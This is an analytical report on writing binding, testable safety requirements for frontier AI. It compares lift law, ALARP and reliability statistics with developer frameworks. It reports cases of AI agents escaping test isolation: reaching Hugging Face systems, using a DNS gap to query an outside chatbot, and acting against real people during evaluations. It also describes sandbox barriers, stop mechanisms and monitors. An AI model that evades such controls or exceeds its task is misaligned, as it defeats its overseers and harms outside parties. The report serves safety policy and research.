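# Safety requirements for advanced AI as engineering constraints: the evidence and institutions that would make them binding

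## What makes a safety requirement testable and binding

A safety requirement states what a system, or the company that develops it, must or must not do, precisely enough that someone can check whether it is met. Engineers write such requirements for aircraft, nuclear reactors and lifts, and regulators use them to decide what may operate. This practice has come late to advanced artificial intelligence. *Affirmative safety* (2024), a proposal for regulating high-risk AI, recounts that 28 countries acknowledged at a 2023 summit in Britain that AI could cause catastrophic harm. An acknowledgement of that kind does not set a requirement that an inspector could check.

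Much of the work of turning such worries into rules has fallen to frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable AI models. Some publish a safety framework, which sets out the dangers the company tests for and what it will do if a model reaches them. These rules can fail because they are too vague to test, or because they are testable but leave the company free to ignore the result. Older branches of engineering have long experience with both problems.

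### From hazard to acceptance criterion

Writing a safety requirement starts with a hazard, a state of a system that can lead to harm. *ALARP "at a glance"*, a guide that Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), wrote for its own staff, gives the example of water on a staircase. Risk is how likely the hazard is to cause harm, together with how bad that harm would be.

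Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*, describe how engineers get from hazards to requirements in a system such as an autopilot. The engineers first describe the system's environment and what it is to do there. They then look for hazards, which are circumstances in which the system's behavior in that environment could cause harm, such as the aircraft's nose pitching down without a command. They write safety requirements that eliminate or limit each hazard, and check that the requirements cover all of them. After that, they specify how the system will work, build it, and compare the result with the requirements. They repeat the process when a safeguard introduces new ways to fail. For example, if they add a suppression system because fire in the electronics bay is a hazard, they then have to ask what happens when the suppression system fails.

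Passenger lift regulation follows the same steps on a smaller scale. One hazard is that a loaded car could move on its own after a power failure or a broken part. *Directive 2014/33/EU of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2014) legally requires lifts to have devices that prevent free fall and uncontrolled movement. Engineers can choose how the device against free fall stops the car, but it must work independently of the ropes and be able to stop the car at its rated load and the highest speed the installer anticipates, without slowing it so sharply that it hurts the people inside.

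An inspector needs a more exact acceptance criterion, which specifies in advance what result counts as meeting the requirement. For lifts, most of these criteria are in technical standards, and the Council of the EU counts 14 that currently interpret the directive. Using the standards is voluntary. According to the European Commission, a manufacturer that follows one gets a legal presumption that its product complies, while a manufacturer that chooses another solution must still meet the law's requirements.

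EN 81-20, the main lift standard, requires the brake on a lift's drive machinery to stop the machine on its own while the car travels downward at its rated speed with 125% of its rated load. The stop must be no harsher than one made by the emergency gear or the buffers at the bottom of the shaft. Anyone with enough weights can load the car, run it and see whether the brake passes.

### Verification and validation

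Verification checks whether engineers built the system as specified, while validation checks whether the specification was right. In 1984 the software engineer Barry Boehm expressed the difference as two questions, "am I building the product right?" and "am I building the right product?", which GlobalSpec's *Requirements Engineering for Software and Systems* reproduces. NASA tells its engineers to keep asking the validation question throughout design, especially in the early phases, when changing direction is still cheap.

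The lift brake shows how a product can pass one check and fail the other. In *Braking Capacity Requirements of Elevators*, Guangchi Liang, a senior lift inspector in Shenzhen, accepts that a brake can meet the 125% criterion in the 2014 edition of EN 81-20 but argues that the criterion is too low. Modern brakes have two sets of components in case one fails. A counterweight balances the empty car plus a share of the rated load, say half. With 125% of the rated load on board, the brake has to hold the remaining 75%. If one of two equal sets fails, the other can hold only 37.5% on top of the balanced half, or 87.5% of the rated load in total, so a full car would slip.

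A second rule in the standard requires a single brake set to handle a full load. But the standard also allows the lift to run at up to 110% of that load, so the rule does not cover loads between 100% and 110%. Liang also objects to defining the test by load alone. If *k* is the test load as a multiple of the rated load, and *q* is the share of the rated load that the counterweight balances, the brake's real margin over a full car is (*k* − *q*)/(1 − *q*). At *k* = 1.25, this is 1.5 when the counterweight balances half the load and 1.42 when it balances 40%. Two lifts can therefore pass the same test with different safety margins. Liang would require one brake set to hold 110% of the load, with a margin of at least 1.25. This is one inspector's opinion, but nobody would have raised the question just by testing lifts against the existing criterion.

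In aviation, validation seems to be the main source of trouble. Bloomfield and Rushby write that no accident of a modern aircraft has come from a failure of verification, although the industry's methods (code review, automated code analysis, and testing) are fairly elementary. They trace all the failures to validation and the steps that feed it, but they give no tally to support this sweeping claim. Their example is the two fatal Boeing 737 crashes involving the flight-control software MCAS, whose designers had not addressed the likelihood and hazards of a single-sensor fault.

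Both kinds of failure may have contributed to the accident in Lisbon on 3 September 2025, when the cable joining the two cars of the Glória funicular broke. The upper car ran downhill and hit a building, and 16 people died. *Lisbon funicular crash cable was substandard* (Majumdar, 2025) summarises the investigators' preliminary report, which found that the cable did not meet the operator's own specification. The BBC's *Lisbon funicular crash initial report reveals litany of failings* adds that nobody had tested the cable before installation. These were lapses of verification, but it is still unclear whether they caused the break. Identical cables had run for 601 days without incident, as Portugal Resident's *Not fit to take passengers* notes, and the final report is now due by the end of March 2027, according to Executive Digest's *Acidente/Elevador* (2026).

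The brake failure looks more like a validation problem. When the cable broke, a safety system cut the power. That disabled the pneumatic brake, and the manual brake was too weak to hold the car alone. According to CTV News, a routine inspection that morning had found nothing unusual. After the accident, the investigators said the city's other funiculars should stay shut until inspectors confirm that their brakes can hold the cars if a cable breaks, which is in effect a new acceptance criterion.

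### How much safety, and how much proof

Engineers set stricter requirements where failure would do more harm. The international standard IEC 61508, which covers electronic safety systems, has four safety integrity levels. According to an encyclopaedia from the ILO, the United Nations labour agency, engineers first analyse the hazards and then assign each protective function a level, which sets a target for how rarely it may fail. A level 1 function reduces risk by a factor of 10 to 100, and a level 4 function by a factor of 10,000 to 100,000, according to Perforce's *What Is IEC 61508?*.

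According to Omron, a maker of industrial controls, the level also affects how rigorously a developer must satisfy the rest of the standard. A worse hazard therefore calls for both a lower failure rate and stronger evidence that the developer has achieved it. Bloomfield and Rushby likewise distinguish how safe a system is from how confident anyone can be in that assessment. In their view, a developer cannot get from everyday reliability to the reliability that critical systems need by trying harder with the same methods. They say that the usual tests of AI models, including red-teaming, in which people deliberately try to make a model misbehave, provide very low confidence.

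IEC 61508 leaves open which level a given application needs. That depends on how much risk is tolerable, which Bloomfield and Rushby call a social and political question. Britain imposes a general duty to keep risk "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP) instead of setting a numerical limit. The courts defined the phrase in 1949 in *Edwards v. National Coal Board*, a case about whether a mine owner should have secured the roof and sides of an underground road. The owner must weigh the risk against the money, time and trouble of removing it, and may leave out a precaution only if these are grossly disproportionate to the risk.

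Under ALARP, a measure stays compulsory well past the point where its cost exceeds its benefit, which is where ordinary cost-benefit analysis would reject it. HSE's guide gives two extreme examples: spending £1 million to spare five employees bruised knees is grossly disproportionate, but spending it to prevent an explosion that could kill 150 people obviously is not. The company has to argue that the cost is grossly disproportionate. In *Austin Rover Group Ltd v Her Majesty's Inspector of Factories* (1990), the House of Lords likewise put the burden on the defendant to show that eliminating the risk was not reasonably practicable.

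Under HSE's more detailed principles, a company cannot justify omitting a precaution on the grounds that it cannot afford it, and a practice that a whole industry follows may still fall short. The greater the risk, the more rigorous the company's argument has to be. If a design does not meet the duty, the regulator may reject the safety case (the company's structured argument that the design is safe enough) or prevent further work.

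ALARP still has weaknesses. HSE has no formula for gross disproportion, and in most cases its inspectors compare a company's precautions with established good practice, which a new technology may not have. HSE also says it could not stop an undertaking by rejecting a design that is essential to the business's purpose. It could only press the business to reduce the design's risks. HSE expects such cases to be rare, but they might be more common in an industry where the hazard comes from the ability the company is selling.

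### Scenarios and requirements

Discussion of advanced AI relies largely on scenarios that describe how harm could come about but include no test of whether anyone has prevented it. In one such scenario, a developer is testing an AI agent, a model that carries out tasks by operating software, in a sealed computing environment. The agent finds a flaw in the software that confines it, reaches the internet and copies itself to a rented server. A developer can assign staff and money to preventing this and still be unable to tell whether it has done enough.

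A requirement aimed at the same danger might be that, during a test, no program the agent starts may connect to a machine outside a fixed list. The acceptance criterion might be that a team of outside specialists, given the agent's level of access and two weeks, fails to make such a connection. These details are invented, but the result would be a pass or a fail.

Running that trial is verification. Validation means checking whether following the rule would prevent the harm, and scenarios help with this. For example, the agent might pass its code through a machine on the list, or persuade an employee to run a file. Each scenario exposes a hazard that the first draft of the rule missed and may lead to another requirement.

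Someone can always write one more scenario, so a list of scenarios has no natural end. Bloomfield and Rushby describe how engineers of complex systems set a limit with design basis events, which are justified worst cases that a system must withstand. For a nuclear plant, one might be the largest credible tsunami. In the example, the two-week team of specialists marks the limit, and the requirement would not cover a more skilled agent. Bloomfield and Rushby doubt that anyone can easily list a sufficient set of such events for AI, which can go wrong in so many ways.

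They see two further obstacles. First, hazards depend on where a system is used, and the developer of a general-purpose model does not know where its customers will use it. This dependence is why the American aviation regulator certifies aircraft, engines and propellers but never software by itself. Second, nobody understands in detail how a trained model produces its behaviour, so it is hard to check the model against a specification. One response is to add a guard, a simpler component outside the model that blocks unsafe actions and that engineers can check thoroughly. The connection rule uses this approach, since engineers can test the network block without knowing what the agent is inclined to do.

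### Four conditions for a binding requirement

A requirement is binding when failing to meet it changes what a developer may do, whether or not the developer agrees. The test used here has four conditions and is original to this report. No statute or standard lists the conditions together, though each has precedents in the rules described above.

1. **The test is fixed in advance.** A developer that can set the pass mark after seeing the result will seldom fail.
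2. **The developer carries the burden of proof.** Missing or ambiguous evidence counts against going ahead.
3. **Someone who does not gain from a yes can refuse.** That person or body needs the power to say no as well as the knowledge to judge.
4. **Going ahead regardless has a cost.** The cost has to be large enough to matter to the company concerned.

European lift law makes safety requirements fairly testable and binding. Under the European Union's directive, the final inspection includes a static test at 1.25 times the rated load, and the installer must ensure that the lift complies. An outside inspection body can refuse to issue the certificate. If it issues one, the installer must keep it available to national authorities for ten years. The main weakness is that the installer chooses the inspection body. The directive limits this weakness by allowing the installer to apply to only one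 body and requiring the installer to return to the same body after a refusal.

ALARP is weaker on fixing the test in advance, because so much depends on judgement, but strong on the other three. The Glória funicular had a test, a written cable specification, but the operator's internal controls repeatedly let through cables that did not meet it. Nobody outside the company was regularly in a position to refuse them, and the investigators contrasted Portugal with European countries where public authorities periodically supervise funiculars.

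*Affirmative safety* would apply much of this to AI. Regulators would set the limits, and developers would have to show that they stay below them. One illustrative limit is a 1 in 100,000 chance that AI-enabled biological weapons lead to a major global security risk. With a safety framework alone, the developer can fix its tests in advance and place the burden of proof on its own staff, but any refusal to release the model, and any penalty for overriding that refusal, would have to come from inside the company that wants to release it.

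## How concerns about advanced AI are written as requirements

Frontier developers have published many rules for themselves, and an inspector would have to check different things for different kinds of rule. Some rules depend on how capable a model is, and others on how fast a safeguard works, whether staff finished a review on time, or how the model behaves. OpenAI's documents include examples of every kind. The company rewrote much of its rulebook in autumn 2026, after its models broke out of a test environment in July, and in November it proposed a limit on how capable anyone's models may become.

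### Five forms of requirement

A capability threshold requires safeguards once a model reaches a stated level of ability. The *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI's main safety framework, has levels called High and Critical. OpenAI commits not to deploy a model that reaches High until it has "sufficiently minimized" the risks. A model that reaches Critical needs safeguards during development, even if OpenAI does not plan to release it.

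Releasing a High model with poor safeguards would break this rule. To prove a breach, someone would have to show both that the model had reached High and that the safeguards were insufficient. The word "sufficiently" is open to wide interpretation. An internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, the company's leaders approve or reject the recommendation, and a board committee oversees their decisions.

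Whether a model reaches the threshold also depends on how thoroughly the developer tests it. In *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, lists promises that recur across developers' frameworks. They include halting development if dangerous capabilities arrive before the safeguards do, and testing models in a way that does not underestimate them. The first promise means little without the second, because a developer that makes a weak effort at elicitation (drawing out the most a model can do) will find its model below the threshold, and the promise to halt will not apply.

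A requirement that includes a performance figure leaves less room for dispute about whether a system meets it. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system that tracks the company's research jobs and halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. OpenAI gives this figure as a description of the system, but it would work equally well as an acceptance criterion, under which a system that took 40 seconds to halt the output would fail.

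Some rules require the developer to carry out a process but don't specify the result. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which accompanies its Preparedness Framework, covers the company's legal duties. According to Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*, OpenAI has committed under European rules to consider at least every six months whether the safety reports on its most capable models need updating. It also formally assesses the framework at least once a year. It would be easy to prove that OpenAI had failed to meet one of these deadlines.

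OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposes a more consequential process duty. It argues that "structured safety documentation should be required" before a developer continues any frontier run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and feedback. A bad document would satisfy such a rule unless someone also set a standard for its contents.

Rules of behaviour apply to the model itself. Before OpenAI's staff may use a new model outside its isolated research environment, the company tests it for particular failures, such as getting round safety or security restrictions, according to the Japanese news article *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (日本時事新聞, 2026). A single evasion breaks a rule that the model must never evade a restriction, but no number of clean tests proves that the model will obey in a situation nobody tried. OpenAI also replays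 work logs from Codex, its coding assistant, to measure how a model tends to behave. The result is a rate, and someone has to decide what rate is acceptable.

A capability ceiling would forbid a developer from building a model above a certain level of capability, or from continuing to build, until some condition is met. Good safeguards alone would not excuse a breach unless they were that condition. Nobody has yet set a numerical ceiling for frontier models, although OpenAI has suggested a way to measure one.

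### A worked example: training offline, with a 35-second stop

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, divides a model's life into research, use by the company's own staff, and release to the public. Its rules for the research stage come closest to an engineering requirement.

The hazard is a model that can reach outside systems before its training is finished. In July, during an internal cybersecurity evaluation, OpenAI's models bypassed the controls meant to keep them off the internet and broke into systems belonging to Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. According to 日本時事新聞, OpenAI treats research as a risky stage because the models have not finished the safety training and reviews that precede release, researchers sometimes run them in much larger groups than customers do, and training involves huge numbers of actions that no person looks at one by one.

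OpenAI says frontier models must train with no connection to the internet. Three barriers enforce this. A sandbox restricts what the model can access, a virtual machine separates its work from the host computer, and a boundary around the whole cluster cuts it off from the internet. If a model gets out anyway, the Control Room has to stop its output within 35 seconds of an order to do so.

OpenAI tests the barriers by continually having groups of its strongest models try to reach the internet or break through. The stop is simpler to check. An inspector could order a halt on a running job, measure how long output continues, and repeat this on different kinds of jobs. The inspector should also switch off the Control Room, since OpenAI says this stops model output too.

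Some of the design makes the 35-second figure more believable. The stop acts on the shared infrastructure that runs the models, so it does not depend on each researcher remembering to write a stop function. OpenAI also explains that the delay occurs because the software that checks whether a job may run stores its answer for a short time, so a withdrawn permission does not take effect immediately. The company is working to reduce the delay to zero.

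But the time limit starts only when someone gives the order to stop. On 20 September, an agent doing a training task that involved search found a gap in the set-up of DNS, the system that turns internet names into addresses, and used it to send questions to an outside chatbot. Monitoring software flagged this within 15 minutes and a person began checking three minutes later, yet the work stopped only after two and a half hours. A 35-second limit on the final step would have left nearly all of that delay in place.

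OpenAI's rules now close part of this gap. When monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet, the system automatically stops the work and calls the security team. Detection time then matters most, and the 35-second figure doesn't limit it. If detection took 15 minutes again, the model would still be online for more than 15 minutes.

Many agents can also do a lot of work in 35 seconds. OpenAI's example of a large research set-up is the 10,000 agents it used on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question in mathematics. Running in parallel for 35 seconds, that many agents can do up to 97 hours of combined work. Stopping their output would not undo anything they had already done, such as starting a program on somebody else's server.

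The isolation test uses OpenAI's strongest existing models to attack the barriers, but the model in training may turn out stronger. Passing the test therefore shows only that the barriers hold against the existing models.

The whole requirement also lapses when the model leaves research and staff start using it for real work. The model can then reach the internet and the company's Slack messages, source code and internal infrastructure. OpenAI calls this a major change in risk and requires a safety review first. After the review, OpenAI relies less on isolation and more on the model's own alignment (its tendency to act as its developers intend), classifiers that block dangerous requests, and monitoring. The Safety Advisory Group may examine decisions at each stage, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees them. OpenAI itself chose the 35 seconds, runs the tests, and decides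 what happens after a failure.

### A ceiling measured by perplexity

Four days after those rules came out, OpenAI's chief scientist proposed in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that all developers compare their models by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, and use it to inform shared safety standards (Pachocki, 2026).

A language model reads text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives a probability to every token that could come next. To score the model, a tester takes text it has not seen and notes the probability it gave to each token that did come next. If the text has *N* tokens and those probabilities are *p*₁ to *p*ₙ, then

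log-perplexity = −(ln *p*₁ + ln *p*₂ + … + ln *p*ₙ) / *N*

and perplexity is *e* raised to that power. A model that gave every correct token a probability of one half would have a perplexity of 2, as though it were choosing between two equally likely options each time. Its log-perplexity would be 0.69. Better prediction means a lower score, so a ceiling on capability is a floor under this number.

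OpenAI published its own models' scores with the essay. *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that they fall from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to under 0.8 for the newest models. These must be log-perplexities, because perplexity cannot go below 1. If the logarithms are natural, as in the formula, the geometric average of the probabilities the models gave to the right token rose from about 37% to more than 45%.

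Pachocki expects "further transformative capabilities" once models enter a window of roughly 0.68 to 0.7, but says he does not know what those capabilities will be. In the same passage, he expects current methods of auditing a model's alignment to get worse and models to become more aware that they are being tested (quoted in David Manheim, 2026, *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*). Pachocki offers the window as a forecast, not as the limit, and names no other figure.

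He proposes that developers commit to common limits, "based on perplexity and other measurements", and stay below them until they can understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. The industry would agree in advance on a concrete milestone for going further. His example is a successor to chain-of-thought monitors, which read the reasoning that a model writes out as it works. This puts the burden of proof in the right place, since development beyond the limits waits until the milestone is reached. The milestone still needs its own acceptance criterion, because someone will have to decide how much a new monitor must catch to count as a successor.

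Manheim objects to the measurement because companies cut text into tokens differently. He says Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI does, so the same skill at prediction gives it a lower score per token.

Suppose two models predict the same 400-character passage equally well, so that the terms −ln *p* add up to 84 for each. The first model splits the passage into 100 tokens and scores 84/100 = 0.84. The second splits it into 120 and scores 84/120 = 0.70, which is on the edge of Pachocki's window. A limit at 0.75 would stop the second developer and let the first continue, though neither model is better.

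Dividing by characters fixes the example, because both models then score 84/400 = 0.21. Yo Shavit, Boaz Barak and Joshua Achiam defended the essay, replying that it was not a specific proposal and that the adjustment was not hard. Manheim accepts that the wording leaves room for the adjustment, but he objects that a good-faith attempt at a common rule should not leave rivals to explain why it needs correcting before it is fair to them.

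Even in a fair unit, perplexity leaves out much of what makes a model capable, because it describes pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart, differ little on OpenAI's graph. Nearly all the progress between them came from later training and from teaching models to reason at length. A perplexity limit set just beyond GPT-4 would have allowed all of that progress. Mowshowitz still thinks the measure is useful and wants other companies to publish their perplexity figures. He notes a concern that the graph may not correct for OpenAI's change of tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o.

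In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov measured how fast reasoning models whose weights anyone can download improved on a general capability index when perplexity stayed the same. Their scores rose 52% as fast as those of the best such models overall, with a 95% confidence interval of 35% to 75%. If closed models behave the same way, a cap on perplexity could at most roughly halve the speed of progress. Ivanov is unsure that they do, especially since a cap would push companies to put all their effort into methods it doesn't restrict.

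Commenting on Manheim's post, Zach Stein-Perlman suggests that a developer could also cheat by deliberately raising a model's perplexity while barely harming the abilities the developer cares about. Manheim agrees that this sabotage would be easy on a known set of text, but thinks most other measures would be even easier to game. Stein-Perlman would rather cap computing power. He also doubts that anyone knows how to get strong evidence that it is safe to resume, in which case a conditional limit could become permanent, or developers could loosen the condition.

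Eight days after Pachocki's essay, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and president, Greg Brockman, took up the idea in the company's *People must remain in control of the future*. Their first principle is that superintelligence should be limited in how capable it becomes relative to people, with limits that can loosen as safety methods improve and human abilities grow. Their second is that a developer should have to show that it has enough safeguards before passing each threshold. They say the first threshold should depend on whether people can still monitor what models do.

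Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, reports that the essay gives no figure for the first limit. Perplexity cannot supply one by itself, because it ranks models against each other and the principle concerns their ability relative to people. The essay also names no one to check that companies comply and no consequence for those that do not. Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, a short commentary with the same title as the essay, calls the proposal a fancy way of saying there are no limits. That is a little harsh, since a company that signed up to the second principle would have to provide evidence before each step, but no developer could fail to meet the proposal as written.

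### Practices from the UK AI Security Institute

Governments have been slower to write requirements of their own. On 12 October 2026 Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, published *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development*, its view of the technical practices developers most urgently need. AISI considers these practices urgent because capabilities have outpaced several of the existing practices for managing risk. Risks also now arise earlier, while a model is still in development, so checks made just before release come too late for them.

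AISI wants to help the industry settle on good practice, which could later inform formal technical standards. It says it is not seeking to mandate requirements. Europe's lift standards are also voluntary, but they are backed by a law, and Britain has no such law for frontier AI.

AISI had just applied a stricter rule to itself. During one of its cybersecurity evaluations, AI agents with internet access took sustained action against real people, well outside their task. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes how it paused its riskiest cyber evaluations and committed not to resume them until it had tightened control of internet access, begun monitoring evaluations in real time, and reconsidered how it designs evaluations and their environments. By 1 October it had made the changes and could resume most of its evaluation work.

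This was a real stop, and the condition for lifting it came first. An inspector could check the network controls and the monitoring fairly directly. "Reconsider the design" requires only a process, so AISI could meet it by thinking hard without changing much. AISI also judged for itself when it had done enough, although it had support from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre.

### Whether anyone can specify a general-purpose model

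Some critics think the attempt to write safety requirements for a general-purpose model is mistaken, because the model, unlike a lift, has no fixed job or setting. Manheim has argued that a system cannot be called safe if no one has defined what would make it unsafe. On this view, a developer that reports good results on safety tests has shown only how the model did on those tests, and the further claim that the model is safe has no meaning.

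Whether an answer about drug doses is dangerous depends on who is asking and what they will do with it, not just on the text. An engineer would first want to know whether the system is the model alone or includes its tools, filters and human supervisors, and under what conditions it will operate. The safety researchers John McDermid, Yan Jia and Ibrahim Habli similarly note that traditional safety engineering assesses a system in its setting, such as a self-driving car on particular roads at particular speeds. Frontier AI researchers, by contrast, tend to assess the model apart from any setting, for instance by asking whether it could evade human control.

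OpenAI's own writing partly supports the critics. OpenAI treats safety cases as a distant goal and doubts that it can yet make them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because new complexity emerges at each level of capability. Pachocki concedes that developers may not be testing today for the capabilities he expects next, and developers can't write acceptance criteria for abilities that no one has thought of.

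Still, a developer can write a firm requirement for a model's surroundings, as with the network block described earlier. The offline rule and the 35-second stop both have a clear boundary and clear conditions. Here the developer has named one unsafe state and built barriers against it, as Manheim argues developers must. This does not make the model safe in general.

A developer can also rule out some harms regardless of use. According to 日本時事新聞, OpenAI applies the same classifiers to its own staff as to the public, to block help with cyberattacks and biological weapons. A developer can prohibit help with building a biological weapon without describing the customer's business. But someone must still decide what separates such help from ordinary biology, and OpenAI's separate programme for vetted life scientists suggests that the answer depends on the user.

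The objection gets stronger as a model moves from research to public use. In research, OpenAI relies mainly on isolation and monitoring, which engineers can specify. It relies more on alignment when staff use the model, and more still when customers do, but alignment has the weakest specification. By then the users, tasks and environments are also too varied to list. A company that builds on the model for one purpose, such as sorting insurance claims, can write requirements for that use. But the original developer cannot write them for that company, and many people use the model directly.

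A ceiling on capability is partly a response to this difficulty. Developers who cannot list what a more capable model might do wrong can still agree not to build it until they have better ways to monitor it. This rule is crude because it would hold back harmless abilities along with dangerous ones.

Deciding which harms from AI are acceptable is partly a political matter. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by the British Parliament's Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, identifies ten gaps in the country's arrangements for AI safety. The first is that nobody has defined which harms are acceptable or set risk thresholds, meaning limits on how likely and how severe a harm may be. The committee wants the government to make those decisions with advice from researchers and industry, and to answer to Parliament for them.

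## How much testing it takes to show that a failure is rare

A risk threshold such as "no more than one failure in a million uses" is precise enough to serve as an acceptance criterion. The most direct way to check it is to use the system many times and count the failures. Simple statistics give the number of trials needed, which for the rarest failures is far more than anyone can run. Testers must also be able to repeat the trial, so this method cannot check a limit on the chance of a single catastrophe.

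### The failure-rate bound

Suppose a system fails with probability *p* each time someone uses it, and one use has no effect on the next. The chance of *n* uses without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which is close to *e*^(−*np*) when *p* is small. After a clean run, a tester can rule out any value of *p* that would have made such a run unlikely. By convention, "unlikely" usually means less than 5% of the time. The borderline value satisfies

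*e*^(−*np*) = 0.05, so *np* = ln 20 ≈ 3

If *n* trials produce no failures, the 95% upper bound on the failure probability is about 3/*n*. After 300 trials without a failure, the bound is 1%. The true probability may be much lower, but the trials cannot show it. Showing that the failure probability is below *p* therefore takes about 3/*p* trials without a failure.

A system that fails with probability *p* on each trial will fail at most once in *n* trials with a probability of about *e*^(−*np*)(1 + *np*), which falls to 5% when *np* is about 4.7. One failure during the test therefore raises the number of trials needed from 3/*p* to 4.7/*p*, and a second raises it to 6.3/*p*.

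The tester has to decide beforehand how many failures to allow. Suppose a company plans for 3/*p* clean trials, sees one failure, and then extends the test to 4.7/*p* trials in the hope of seeing no more. This gives the system two chances to pass, so a system whose failure rate is exactly at the limit would pass about 7.6% of the time instead of 5%. Each further extension would raise that chance.

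| Failure probability per use | Clean trials needed | Trials needed with one failure | Failures a day at 100 million uses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 47,000 | 10,000 |
| 1 in a million | 3 million | 4.7 million | 100 |
| 1 in 100 million | 300 million | 470 million | 1 |
| 1 in a billion | 3 billion | 4.7 billion | 0.1 |

A developer could probably afford three million short trials of a chatbot. But if people use the chatbot 100 million times a day, a failure rate of one in a million still means about 100 failures a day. To show through testing alone that it should expect no more than one failure in a given number of uses, the developer needs three times that many trials with no failures.

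Aviation's best-known target is fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion hours of operation. A single machine would have to run for about 342,000 years without such a failure to demonstrate that it meets the target. The target is still reasonable. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, note that a system that only just met it would have about a 10% chance of failing catastrophically at least once in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years.

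### What engineers concluded about software

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), NASA engineers Butler and Finelli looked for ways to avoid such long tests and found none. Running many copies at once helps too little. If a system fails on average once in 10 billion hours, 10,000 copies would still take about 114 years to produce one failure.

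They also considered reliability growth models, which use the record of bugs found and fixed to predict how reliable a program has become. In one experimental program, removing successive bugs had cut the failure probability per input from 98% to below 0.1%. If that trend continued, reaching a one-in-a-billion chance of failure in a ten-hour flight would require removing 23 bugs, and finding the last would take about 340,000 years. Testing finds the frequent faults first, so those that remain take longer to find, and fixing them improves reliability less. Littlewood and Strigini found the same diminishing returns in a military-style command and control system. Early on, testers had to run the system for 22 times its estimated mean time to failure to establish that estimate. Once the system had become more reliable, they had to run it for 70 times the estimate.

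Redundancy does not remove the need for long tests, because redundant programs can fail together. Suppose three teams each write a version of a program, each version fails once in a million runs, and the system follows the majority. If the versions fail independently, two will fail together only about three times in a trillion runs. But programmers tend to make mistakes on the same hard inputs. Butler and Finelli cite an experiment in which Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs and found far more shared failures than if the versions had failed independently. Ruling out rare shared failures would take a test as long as the one redundancy was supposed to avoid.

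The same arithmetic applies to self-driving cars. In *Driving to Safety*, a report for the research organisation RAND, Kalra and Paddock (2016) start from the American rate of 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that self-driving cars do no worse, the cars would have to cover 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years to do this. If one death occurred, the bound above would raise the required distance to about 435 million miles. Measuring the death rate to within 20%, instead of just showing that it is low enough, would take the same fleet about 8.8 billion miles and 400 years. Injuries are more common, so a few million miles could be enough to show that the injury rate is no worse.

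### What engineers do instead

Aircraft and reactors are in service, so engineers must get their confidence from something besides testing. Some of it comes from what they knew before the test, and Littlewood and Strigini show how much that prior knowledge has to contribute. An observer with no prior opinion who watches a system run for *t* hours without failing should give even odds that it will last another *t* hours, so even odds on a billion hours require a billion hours of watching. An observer who wants even odds on a million hours but will test for only a thousand must have almost all of that confidence before the test begins.

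Such a belief needs its own support, which engineers get by changing a proven design in small steps, keeping the design simple, and building in a margin for worse conditions than they expect. A developer's good record is weaker support than it sounds. If a method has produced a sufficiently reliable system in all of its first ten uses, and nothing else is known about it, Littlewood and Strigini's formula gives about a 92% chance that the eleventh will be reliable too. That leaves about an 8% chance that it won't be, which is far higher than one in a billion.

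Engineers also design systems so that no single piece of software has to be extraordinarily reliable. Littlewood and Strigini report that guidelines for Britain's nuclear industry barred anyone from assuming that safety-critical software fails less than once in 10,000 demands. A tester can check a failure rate of one in 10,000 with 30,000 failure-free trials, and any further reliability has to come from separate safety mechanisms. Two mechanisms that each fail once in 10,000 demands would fail together once in 100 million, if their failures were independent. Engineers make independence more plausible by giving the mechanisms different designs and keeping them physically apart, but they still have to argue that the failures are independent.

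Limiting use also reduces the harm while evidence accumulates, though it doesn't make the system more reliable. A system that fails once in a million uses will fail about once every 100 days if people use it 10,000 times a day.

The certification guidance for airliner software quoted by Littlewood and Strigini set no numerical failure rate, because no available method could support one, and relied on good development practice instead. IEC 61508, the standard with four safety integrity levels, highly recommends statistical testing at its top level. But *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* points out that the standard also states that such testing can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability.

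### Three assumptions that advanced AI breaks

The bound of 3/*n* holds only if the trials resemble real use and are independent of each other, and if no one is deliberately trying to cause the failure. Flight software meets these conditions imperfectly, and a general-purpose AI model can fall far short of all three.

**Trials drawn from real use.** Small changes in wording can change a model's failure rate enormously. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) had one model reword 309 harmful requests 25 times each, without trying to trick the models under test. They estimated that Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from Meta, had about a 1 in 8 million chance of giving a harmful answer when asked for the best way to spread xenophobic attitudes, but a 28% chance for one rewording of that question. A tester who used only the original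 question could have run millions of trials without seeing a harmful answer and learned almost nothing about the risk from the rewording.

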